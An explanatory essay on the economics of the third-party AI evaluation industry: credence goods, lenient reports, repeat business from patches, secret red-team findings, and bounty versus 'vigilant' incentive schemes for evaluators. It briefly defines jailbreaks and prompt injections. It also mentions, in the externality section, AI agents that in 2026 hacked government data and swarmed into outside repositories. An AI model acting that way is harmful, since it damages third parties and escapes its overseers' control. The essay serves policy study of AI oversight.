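# Could a third-party AI evaluation industry profit from models staying unsafe?

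## Who tests AI models for safety, and who pays?

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside an AI company test its models or check the company itself. A developer (a company that trains and releases AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI) normally tests a new model itself before release. It may also bring in an evaluator, which can be a firm, a nonprofit or a government institute. The evaluator looks for dangerous abilities, tries to get past the model's safeguards, or examines how the developer manages risk. Some of the results appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risks.

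Customers can do little of this checking themselves. A bank that buys access to a model can see whether it drafts a decent letter, but not whether a clever enough attack would make it leak customer records, and the bank may not find out for years. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after buying it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI models as credence goods, with buyers using test scores as stand-ins for abilities they cannot assess directly. The quality of an evaluation is similarly hard to judge. If a report lists no serious faults, the model may be sound or the evaluators may not have looked very hard, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell which.

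The developer also holds most of what an evaluator needs, including the unreleased model and the internal logs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the largest developers therefore control most of the process, including who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they are hardly neutral, but the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives a similar account. In its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), developers decide when to bring in outside testers and how deep the testing goes, based on how useful they think it will be.

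### What evaluators sell

The most familiar product is the capability test, which scores a model on a set of tasks. In safety work, the tasks substitute for things that are too dangerous to test directly, such as making a pathogen. A bad result can be expensive for the developer because, under the risk frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a model that crosses a danger threshold needs extra safeguards. The developer then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going on. People can also disagree about what a score means, since a biology quiz may measure skill at building weapons or just general knowledge of microbiology.

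Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. The buyer gets a list of attacks that worked. These are typically jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file for the model to follow. A long list is more informative than a short one, because a short list may leave out attacks that a better attacker would find.

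Developers pay outsiders to do this work for several reasons. They may want confirmation, in which the evaluator re-runs or reviews the developer's own tests, or what the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness, in which the evaluator uses its own methods. They may also lack expertise or staff and bring in outside help, which the Forum calls supplementation. Supplementation is more like contract work than oversight, but a count of "third-party evaluations" may well include it.

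An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and ends in a report that others may rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. It grades audits on four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. The paper places the best current practice at level one and says nobody can yet reach levels three and four. Several of its authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which might do the auditing, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) supports the paper on access, reporting that most outside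 evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) were done without any view of the developer's live internal systems.

A certificate is an evaluator's public statement that a product or firm meets a standard. For frontier AI safety, much of the system for issuing certificates has yet to be built. American legislators have considered independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government would license to check AI developers against public safety goals. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate such bodies, though no developer has to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding cover one version of a system in one setting, so an updated model would need a new review. This makes sense because models change quickly, but it would also give evaluators repeat business.

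The rest of the industry sells tools. Some firms sell software that customers use to attack or score their own AI systems. Others keep private benchmarks, which are sets of test questions kept secret so that developers can't train models on the answers. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, buyers, funders and regulators, with language models playing some of the institutions. When the simulated evaluator switched from public to private benchmarks, scores on most benchmarks moved closer to what users experienced, but scores on a few moved further away. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast.

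### Who buys

Developers pay for AI tests, as do companies that deploy AI and want to choose between models or check products they have built on one. Governments and charitable donors also buy evaluations, usually for the public's benefit rather than their own. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes similar options for developing new tests: a government agency may write them itself, work with contractors, or leave the job to grant-funded outsiders or the AI companies.

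Lawmakers are now adding to the demand for safety evaluations. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models also provides for outside evaluation. Under the Illinois statute, the developer must "retain" the auditor, so the law appears to guarantee auditors a market while keeping the arrangement in which the developer chooses and pays its evaluator.

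*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, gives the most direct count of who tests AI models. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations in-house, which leaves roughly 166 for outsiders, or about two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next, as do the philanthropies, companies and governments that fund them, and the funding is more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance. In some cases, a developer funds an evaluator that helps to test its models.

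The 68% is a share of evaluations and does not measure effort or money; a quick automated test and a long red-teaming campaign may each count once. Developers write the system cards themselves, so tests they chose not to cite do not appear. The funding links depend on what evaluators and funders disclose. Donors often announce their grants, while commercial firms often keep client work confidential, so most of the undisclosed links are probably commercial. The mapping therefore probably understates how much developer money reaches evaluators.

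It also leaves out research that outsiders do uninvited and developers never cite. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) surveyed work by developers and outsiders on subjects such as bias, privacy and labour practices. They found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Outsiders evidently do a lot of testing, but their work is much less visible in the documents that accompany a release.

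### Alice and Vals AI

Two commercial firms that test AI models raised money in August 2026. One is Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, which spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to attack AI models in safety tests. Its new round of $140 million brought its total funding to $280 million (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*). Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg the firm was worth close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million.

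Alice names Anthropic, Google and Cohere among its clients. Before a model ships, Alice's researchers try to break it with malicious prompts and simulated tasks. After release, the work moves to the companies that use the model, which add their own policies to the developer's safeguards and run simulated attacks to find data leaks and breaches of their rules. One model can therefore bring in money twice, first from the developer and then from the developer's customers. Schwartz would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested, citing confidentiality, and a mapping of system cards can miss confidential relationships like these.

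Schwartz has also said that "there are infinite ways to break an AI". That may well be right, in which case a firm that sells attacks will not run out of work. Investors are presumably aware of this.

Vals AI mainly writes benchmarks that measure whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, though it has begun to publish risk benchmarks too, including one on cybersecurity. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026), the company's own announcement, reports a $40 million funding round at a $400 million valuation and eightfold revenue growth "compared with all of 2025". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals AI's results in the documents they publish with their models.

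Vals AI says on its website that it keeps three sets of questions for most of its own benchmarks. It publishes a small set to show what the questions look like. It licenses a larger private set to companies for internal use, with statistical evidence that results on it track results on the real test. The third set is the real test, which never leaves the company. This design guards well against cheating, but it also means that a developer who buys a licence gets good practice material from the company that tests its models. The published scores also help Vals AI sell its private evaluations, which the market research firm Sacra says are credible enough to sell because of the public benchmarks.

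8VC, an investor in Vals, is less worried. Its *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* calls the maker of measuring instruments "independent by construction" and cites credit rating agencies as a precedent. The comparison is awkward because bond issuers commonly pay the agencies that rate them.

The two businesses would fare quite differently if models became safe, a difference often lost in talk of what "the evaluation industry" wants. If developers found a root-cause fix for jailbreaks, meaning a change that removes the whole class of failures, Alice would lose a good part of what it sells. Vals AI would lose very little, because it needs models to keep changing and buyers to stay unsure which one is best.

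### Donors and governments

Some evaluators rely on donations. The charity Founders Pledge describes a grant of $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules for general-purpose models. Another of its grants pays for related tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI. In this arrangement, a donor pays, a nonprofit runs the tests and a regulator uses the results, so the developer has no fee to withhold. However, the funding is small. Alice's August funding round would cover the Apart grant 700 times over, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to fund the work needed.

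Nonprofit evaluators can also have commercial ties, so the line between donor-funded and commercial evaluators is not always clear. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that also runs AI benchmarks, charges partners at least as much for its work as industry consultants do. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. This is a mild case, because it says so openly, commits to disclosing industry sponsorship, and puts any profit back into its mission.

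Government institutes do not depend on fees from the developers whose models they test. The best established is Britain's AI Security Institute. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023, and its mission is to inform governments. A public institute that annoys a developer keeps its budget but may lose access to the developer's models.

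In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an evaluator as independent only if it can form and publish its own judgements without undue influence from the developer or its infrastructure supplier, has the means to run and repeat its tests, and can keep operating over time. An evaluator can fall short because of its funding, or because it relies on free computing credits that the provider can withdraw. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes, and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Public funding allowed Kenya's institute to take part but gave it little control over the tests. It began with annotation and moved on to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

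### Externality, conflict of interest and moral hazard

Three ideas from economics come up constantly in arguments about this market, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Kalkar and colleagues recount that in 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into government data and swarmed into outside repositories. The victims of such incidents may never have bought anything from the developer. A developer deciding whether another month of testing is worth the delay considers harm to these people only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. An evaluator's fee also leaves out the rest of that harm, because it reflects what the test is worth to whoever is paying.

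In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's model, Claude. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 of the firm's staff. This creates a conflict of interest, because a damning report would hurt a product that Accenture's own consultants sell, though it doesn't prove that the evaluators will be lenient. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which is paying for the evaluation, itself says that pooled or government money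 would be better.

Moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk because somebody else will bear part of the cost, as when a driver gets careless after buying insurance. In AI, a developer would trim its own testing because an outside evaluator is there to catch what it misses or to share the blame afterwards. Anthropic anticipated this objection and said in its announcement that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, but saying so does not change the incentive. The system cards are slightly reassuring, since developers ran 68% of the cited evaluations themselves and so have clearly not handed testing over to outsiders. However, the count does not show whether they would have tested more without outside evaluators.

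### Profiting from unsafe models and keeping them unsafe

People who are suspicious of the evaluation industry usually mix two claims. The first is that evaluators profit from unsafe models, meaning they would earn less if models were safe. The second is that evaluators help keep models unsafe, because their work or the way clients pay them causes faulty models to reach the public more often or stay faulty for longer.

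Almost by definition, a firm that sells red-teaming would earn less if AI models were safe. Dentists would also earn less if nobody's teeth decayed, but few people conclude that dentists cause decay. A growing market, a large funding round or a long client list is therefore not evidence that red-teaming firms cause models to stay unsafe.

Supporting the second claim requires comparing what happened with what the developer would have done with no evaluator, or with one on different terms. Suppose a developer was going to release a model in May regardless of what anyone found. The red team it hired was paid and perhaps got a few holes closed, so it profited from an unsafe model without prolonging the problem. Now suppose the board was nervous and would have waited until September, but a lenient report reassured it. In that case the evaluator helped put a faulty model on the market. It would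 also have prolonged the problem if it had steered the developer towards a patch (a repair that stops one known failure but leaves its cause in place) when a root-cause fix was within reach.

An evaluator can also help keep models unsafe without profiting from it. A donor-funded institute with too little access to a model might publish a reassuring report in good faith, and the developer might rely on that report to release an unsafe model.

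The risk is an unsafe equilibrium, which could arise without any collusion. Developers would keep releasing faulty models and paying evaluators to test them, and neither side would gain by changing course alone. A developer that delayed a release to make deeper repairs could lose customers to a faster rival, and an evaluator that refused to approve the model could lose the contract to a more lenient one. Both might sincerely prefer a safer product and still carry on, particularly while much of the damage falls on people outside these contracts.

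## How could an evaluator gain from models staying unsafe?

An evaluator could gain in at least five ways. It can get repeat business because patches leave the cause in place, write lenient reports to keep a client, or provide a report that gets a doubtful release approved. It can also sell the remedy along with the test, or charge for findings that stay secret. These conflicts of interest can bias findings in opposite directions, because wanting to keep a client gives a firm reason to find too few problems and having a remedy to sell gives it reason to find too many.

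In each case somebody cannot judge the evaluator's work, so the economics of credence goods is a sensible place to start.

### Mechanics and their customers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, built a general model of these markets. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment fixes both. The customer knows only that something is wrong, but the expert finds out which problem it is and can lie about it. Afterwards the customer can see whether the problem has gone away, but if it has, he cannot tell whether the cheap treatment would have been enough.

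Undertreatment means the customer needs the expensive treatment but gets the cheap one. In AI evaluation, this might be a quick test where the model needed a thorough one, or a patch for a fault that needed a root-cause fix. Overtreatment means the customer gets the expensive treatment when the cheap one would have worked. An example would be a long red-teaming campaign against a harmless chatbot. Overcharging means the customer gets the cheap treatment but pays for the expensive one, as would happen if an evaluator billed for expert attackers when a script did the work.

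Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, in theory, prices alone can keep experts honest if three conditions hold. First, customers must all have the same odds of a major problem and value a repair equally. Second, a customer who accepts a diagnosis must stay with that expert for the treatment. Third, either the customer can check which treatment he got and the expert cannot bill for a different one (verifiability), or the expert cannot get away with a treatment too weak to solve the problem (liability).

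Suppose a small repair costs a garage $20 and a big one costs it $100. If customers can verify which repair was done, the garage can charge $50 and $130 and earn $30 either way, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. Customers who understand this will avoid a garage that earns much more on one than on the other. If garages are liable for getting the car running but customers can't verify which repair was done, garages settle on a single price for both. A garage then takes in the same money whatever it does, so it will choose the cheapest repair that works.

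Without either safeguard, the expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so they stay away unless a working repair is worth enough to them to justify the risk. Competition lowers the price, but customers with a major problem still get the wrong treatment.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested these predictions in a laboratory with 936 participants, who traded as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. With neither liability nor verifiability, sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment, and the market achieved only 18% of the possible gains. Liability raised that share of the gains to 84%. Verifiability should have worked just as well, but the market achieved only 16% with it, partly because sellers hardly ever set the prices that would have removed their temptation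 to cheat.

When buyers with neither safeguard could choose among several sellers, more of them traded and they paid less, but undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%. The rise was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that competition made sellers less honest, but there is no sign that it made them more honest either. Where buyers could verify the treatment, competition roughly doubled the gains to 34%, still far below what liability achieved. Some sellers behaved much better than the theory predicts, and 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round even with neither safeguard.

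Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether competition reduces fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) reviewed the later research in *Credence goods in the literature* and called the effect "at best ambiguous". German garages cheated less when they had more rivals nearby, but Swiss dentists with more rivals recommended just as much needless treatment.

Unlike a car owner, who pays for a repair and suffers if it fails, an AI developer escapes much of the harm from a faulty model. The developer may therefore be content with the kind of fix a car owner would complain about.

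### Repeat business

An evaluator finds an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, and the developer patches it, for instance by blocking that kind of prompt. A few months later a slightly different attack exploits the same weakness, and the developer pays for another test.

*Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models how an expert could bring this about on purpose. He offers a customer with a serious problem a minor treatment, which she accepts because it is cheap. When it fails, she realizes that her problem is serious and that he cheated her. She still goes back to him, because any expert would now recommend the right treatment and finding a new one would cost her more. In one example plotted in the paper, the minor treatment is priced at 2 and the serious one at 5, so she pays 7 for a repair that an honest expert would have sold her for 5. In the model, this cheating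 increases as it gets harder to find another expert.

Switching evaluators is hard for AI developers too, since a new evaluator has to negotiate access and learn the developer's systems from scratch. But the model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the expert knows the lasting repair and eventually sells it, while a red-teaming firm may not know of one. If Alice's chief executive is right that there are infinite ways to break an AI, a lasting repair may not exist.

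If evaluators depend on repeat business, those who expect more work from a developer should be less likely to recommend a known root-cause fix than evaluators on a one-off job. The same kind of fault should also recur across reports, and the same evaluator should keep getting the contract. These two patterns are less informative because they would also appear in an honest market where nobody knew how to fix the fault permanently.

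### Lenient reports

Here the evaluator makes its money by keeping the client happy. The developer chooses among several evaluators, and each knows it may lose next year's contract to a competitor if its report is harsh. So even if the developer never asks for leniency, each evaluator has a reason to concentrate on areas where the model does well, or to describe a serious fault as a minor one. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* raises this worry about any evaluator that needs continuous demand from the companies it assesses.

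Having more evaluators to choose from can make this worse. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 10% chance of passing a faulty model through an honest mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a developer that can try all ten and withhold the reports it dislikes has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass.

If being paid by a developer makes evaluators lenient, a paid evaluator should report fewer or milder faults than one the developer doesn't pay, when both examine the same version of the same model. Another sign would be developers dropping evaluators more often after bad reports than after good ones. Researchers have looked for such patterns among auditors in other industries, where the records go back much further.

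### Reports that make a release possible

Some releases need approval, perhaps from a nervous board, an insurer or a large customer. If the approver would refuse without an outside report, the report can be worth almost as much to the developer as the release itself, and the evaluator can charge accordingly.

An unsafe model can be released even when the evaluator's report is not lenient. An evaluator might test, competently and in good faith, whether a model helps people make pathogens. The board takes the clean result as assurance about the model in general and approves the release, though the model has a fault that nobody looked for. A stricter evaluator running the same test would not have found the fault, because the test did not cover it.

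Honest evaluators can add to the problem. In the model by Xu and colleagues, customers can end up worse off as the share of honest experts rises, because they become more trusting and dishonest experts exploit that trust. Similarly, a careless evaluator's reassuring report is worth more to a developer if most evaluators have earned their good reputations.

If developers buy reports mainly to get releases approved, we would expect tests to cluster just before launches and results to arrive after the launch date is fixed. We would also expect developers to pay more for reports that an approver has requested, and to claim more in their announcements than the tests covered. The best evidence would be a case where a board refused a release and then allowed it after reading a report, but companies seldom publish their board minutes.

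### Selling the test and the remedy

Experts who profit from a treatment tend to find that people need it. Baker (2010), which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, found that American doctors ordered many more MRI scans once they had their own scanners and could bill for the scans.

An evaluator that also sells a filter for harmful prompts has a reason to find such prompts. This incentive may well make models safer if the filter works. It becomes a problem when the evaluator steers the developer towards an annual filter subscription and away from a change to the model that would make the filter unnecessary.

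Ownership can create a weaker form of the same interest. Dina reports that SentinelOne, a listed cybersecurity company, took part in Alice's August funding round and so holds a stake in a firm that sells to the same buyers. This does not show that anyone has biased a test.

The obvious solution is to keep the two businesses apart. Greiner and colleagues (2017), also in the review, tried this in a laboratory experiment with participants playing doctors and patients. When one doctor diagnosed and another treated, overtreatment fell by 26% but undertreatment rose by 19%. Overall, efficiency rose by 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. If AI evaluation works similarly, banning evaluators from selling remedies would reduce false alarms, but some real faults would get too little attention.

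Firms that sell remedies will probably report more faults than firms that don't, especially faults their own products can handle. Firms anxious to keep their clients will probably report fewer. Comparing the two kinds of firm on the same model would give some idea of which pressure is stronger.

### Findings that stay secret

A developer that pays for red-teaming often wants the results kept confidential, and it has a good reason, since anybody can use a published attack. It patches its own model. Other developers whose models have the same weakness hear nothing about it, and the evaluator can sell them the same discovery one at a time. Their models stay vulnerable until they pay for it or find it themselves. Publication would protect more people sooner, but it would leave the evaluator with nothing to sell. (A fee for each fault would give the evaluator a further reason to ration its discoveries.)

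Secrecy about past evaluations probably also helps evaluators get repeat business. Xu and colleagues find that customers do better, and suffer less undertreatment, when experts can see earlier experts' diagnoses. An evaluator who could read all the previous reports on a model might tell the developer that it had paid for the same repair repeatedly.

If paid secrecy matters, an attack that one developer has paid to learn about would probably keep working against other developers' models, and stop working fairly soon after someone publishes it. Evaluators funded by client fees would probably also publish fewer attacks than those funded by grants.

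### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the incentives. Suppose a model has a fault that new attacks keep exploiting, and its developer plans five years ahead. Each year the developer can spend 4 on a test and 1 on patches, and users still suffer harm worth 20. Or it can spend 30 once on a root-cause fix and 4 on a single test to confirm that the fix worked, and the harm stops.

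| Over five years | Patch every year | Root-cause fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (the evaluator's revenue) | 20 | 4 |
| Repairs | 5 | 30 |
| Developer's bill | 25 | 34 |
| Harm to users | 100 | 0 |
| Total cost to society | 125 | 34 |

The fix would save society 91, but it would cost the developer 9 more than patching.

Let *s* be the share of the harm that comes back to the developer through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Patching then costs the developer 25 + 100*s*. Fixing the cause costs 34, so the developer will patch as long as *s* is below 0.09. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would pay 30 to patch, so it patches. A developer that bears 20% would pay 45, so it wants the fix.

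The evaluator takes in five times as much money when the developer patches. Some of that money goes to testers' salaries, but if the evaluator makes any profit on its fee, it will prefer a developer that patches.

When *s* is below 0.09, though, the evaluator profits from the unsafe model but does nothing to keep it unsafe. The developer chooses patching because it is cheaper, and would make the same choice with even the most scrupulous evaluator.

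When the developer bears more than 9% of the harm, a dishonest or careless evaluator can do serious damage. Suppose the developer bears 20%, and the evaluator tells it that the harm is only 5 a year. The developer then expects patching to cost 30, made up of 25 for the patches and a fifth of the 25 in total harm, so it patches. This mistake costs the developer 11 and brings the evaluator an extra 16, while other people bear harm of 80.

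These results depend on the five-year period. Over seven years, patching would cost 35, and the developer would choose the fix even if it bore none of the harm. If a new model replaces the old one after a year and the fix does not carry over, patching costs 25 in total, including all the harm to users, and is the better choice for everybody. AI models change quickly, so the choice depends heavily on whether a root-cause fix would carry over to the next model.

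The example also assumes that the fix is certain to work. If it instead had an even chance of failing, the developer would risk wasting 30 and having to patch anyway. A developer that bears 20% of the harm would then expect to pay 54.5 if it tried the fix and 45 if it just patched. It would therefore not try the fix, even though trying would reduce the expected cost to society as a whole from 125 to 94.5.

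### Could one evaluator really keep models unsafe?

An evaluator probably couldn't keep models unsafe by itself. If it misses a fault or keeps quiet about it, another firm or an academic may find it, and developers run most of their tests themselves anyway. This is a good objection to any story in which an evaluator schemes to preserve faults. The objection is much weaker when *s* is below 0.09, because faults then persist without anyone hiding them. Even if every evaluator found the fault and reported it accurately, the developer would leave the cause in place because removing it costs more than the developer's own share of the harm.

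If an evaluator recommends endless patches to the developer that bears 20% of the harm, a rival can win the client by offering the root-cause fix for 30 and explaining that it would save the developer 11. Competition helps here because the developer wants the fix and has simply had bad advice. The rival still has to prove that its fix will last, since anybody can call a patch a root-cause fix. It could promise a refund if the fault comes back, which amounts to taking on liability by contract.

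The developer that bears 5% of the harm will not buy the fix, however honest the rival is, unless the rival cuts its price from 30 to below 26. For a developer that bears no harm, the price would have to fall below 21. Competition among firms that sell fixes might lower the price that far, as might research that makes fixes cheaper.

Competition among firms that sell *tests* has the opposite effect. It makes patching more attractive by lowering the price of a test, though cheap tests are good in many other ways. If competition halves the price to 2, five years of patching costs 15, compared with 32 for the fix, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.17.

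### Don't doctors live off illness too?

Medicine is a less reassuring comparison than it sounds, because dentists may not cause decay, but some recommend treatment to patients who don't need it. In another study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The rate was 27% when the patient mentioned that other dentists would be looking at his X-ray online, and 29% when he didn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an older Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

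These are cases of overtreatment, whereas the main fear about AI evaluators is that they leave faults in place. But doctors also undertreat when payment encourages it. In an experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2011), medical students tended to give patients too much care when paid a fee for each service and too little when paid a fixed sum for each patient. An evaluator paid a fixed fee per model has a similar reason to skimp on testing.

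Patients are protected from endless half-cures mostly because they are the ones who stay ill. In the example's terms, a patient's share of the harm, *s*, is close to 1, so she complains, finds another doctor or sues. A developer that bears 5% of the harm has much less reason to complain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention one medical case closer to AI, although they leave it out of their model. An insurer and a doctor may both benefit from undertreating a patient whose proper care would be expensive, as long as nobody can prove it.

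## What happens when evaluators are paid only for the faults they find?

An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. A government could try to offset this by paying evaluators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, so that they would lose money by ignoring safety problems. In theory, though, bounties can ruin the market for good evaluation, because an evaluator good enough to deter developers from being unsafe soon has no bounties left to collect.

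### Regulatory markets

The theory grew out of *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), which proposed that a government set goals, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would be evaluators that could also impose requirements and collect fines. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, but could choose which one and switch later.

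The private regulators would devise their own methods. One might demand the data from a company's cars and use machine learning to detect driving that leads to accidents. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but in principle not on leniency, because a regulator that failed the government's tests could lose its licence.

Clark and Hadfield, who both had ties to OpenAI at the time, argue that public budgets cannot keep up with the industry. In 2017 Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while America's National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. A market for regulation would attract private money to the problem, and the government would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They acknowledge that regulators who need customers might help those customers cheat. The independent verification organizations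 that American legislators have been considering resemble this idea, and LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay them too.

### A race with an evaluator watching

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how evaluators and developers might behave in such a market. The model has 50 of each, and a government outside the game sets the payments. Developers compete in pairs to bring a new AI system to market, for a prize worth 100. Safety work costs a developer 1 and slows it down. An unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

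Each evaluator moves first and chooses to be good or poor. A good evaluator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer, and a poor one has no chance. Good tools and staff cost more than developers will pay for, so a good evaluator loses 1 unit for each developer it oversees, while a poor one breaks even. The government can't tell them apart, so a flat subsidy would raise both incomes equally, and evaluators would still earn more by doing poor work.

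Developers can see whether their evaluator is good or bad before they choose how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a good evaluator. An evaluator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one, but the slowed developer still has a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

With a good evaluator, a developer earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does. If the rival is safe, the developer earns 49 by being safe and 36 by being unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, those payoffs fall to 39 and 25. With a poor evaluator, two safe developers would still earn 49 each, but a safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and ends up with −1. To avoid that outcome, both are unsafe and earn 30 each.

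In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. The developer in the earlier patching example would have chosen the root-cause fix if it bore at least 9% of the harm. Here the developer bears all of it, and the race still makes it unsafe. Making developers bear the harm they cause may therefore not be enough if they are also racing each other.

### Why the bounty fails

The government now offers 1.2 per developer. Under the bounty, an evaluator gets the money only for catching an unsafe developer. Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, every evaluator gets the money but has to give it back if it misses unsafe conduct. The table shows what the evaluator earns per developer after paying for quality.

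| How developers behave | Bounty, good evaluator | Bounty, poor evaluator | Vigilant, good evaluator | Vigilant, poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose all the evaluators are good, so the developers are safe. The evaluators find no faults, so they earn no bounties and lose 1 per developer. One of them cuts its quality and breaks even, and the others copy it. Developers then see that nobody competent is watching and become unsafe again.

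The market now stays where it is, because an evaluator would lose money by investing in quality again. If its developers stayed unsafe, it would spend 1 per developer for a 60% chance of being paid 1.2, an average loss of 0.28. If they noticed the improvement and became safe, it would be paid nothing and lose the full 1.

Raising the bounty does not prevent the loss when developers respond to quality. With a bounty of 3, a good evaluator would earn 0.8 from a developer that stayed unsafe. But these developers don't stay unsafe, so the evaluator collects no bounty, whatever its size, and loses 1 again.

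This is an unsafe equilibrium, and it gets slightly worse if poor evaluators occasionally catch an unsafe developer. If they catch one in ten, they earn 0.12 per developer from bounties, while a good evaluator still loses 1. Poor evaluators would then earn a small income from developers' unsafe conduct, and would lose it if they improved.

Bounties also reward false alarms. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators might fake or exaggerate findings, particularly when there is little real misconduct to report. Policing has a similar problem. The economics paper *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) finds that weak penalties for wrongful arrest lead to worse investigations and so to more crime. An AI bounty would presumably also need a penalty for false accusations.

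### Paying for deterrence

Vigilant incentives work because they pay evaluators even when there are no faults to find. If developers are safe only under a good evaluator, this makes good evaluation slightly more profitable than poor evaluation. A good evaluator receives 1.2, spends 1 and keeps 0.2, while a poor one receives 1.2 but has to return it because it didn't notice that its developers were unsafe.

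The payment has to be larger than the difference in profit between poor and good evaluators, which is 1 in this example. If poor evaluators sometimes catch unsafe developers, the payment has to exceed that difference divided by 1 − *d*², where *d* is a poor evaluator's chance of catching an unsafe developer. At *d* = 0.5, it would have to exceed 1.33.

Some evaluators remain poor even when they are paid only for the faults they find. In Bova and colleagues' model, firms copy more successful peers and occasionally try a strategy at random, rather than calculating the best one, so developers sometimes drift into being safe regardless of who evaluates them. A poor evaluator then earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so evaluators start cutting quality, and unsafe developers can return. Quality also doesn't pay if developers are unsafe regardless of what evaluators do, because a good evaluator still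 misses too many of them to keep its money.

Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this last result. Sometimes the speed gained by skipping safety work is worth the risk, and evaluators that give up when they can't deter anyone slow developers less in those cases. They also replaced the market with a government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe conduct. The regulator deterred more of the conduct that society would want to stop, but it also slowed developers when society would have preferred speed.

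However, the basic model measures what society prefers by adding up the developers' earnings. In its language model example, the paper assumes a disaster risk of about 50% and a fourfold speed advantage, and concludes that oversight would mostly slow things down unnecessarily. People outside the industry may well disagree, since they would suffer from some of these disasters. The paper accepts that such harm is very plausible, and finds that overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm is large enough.

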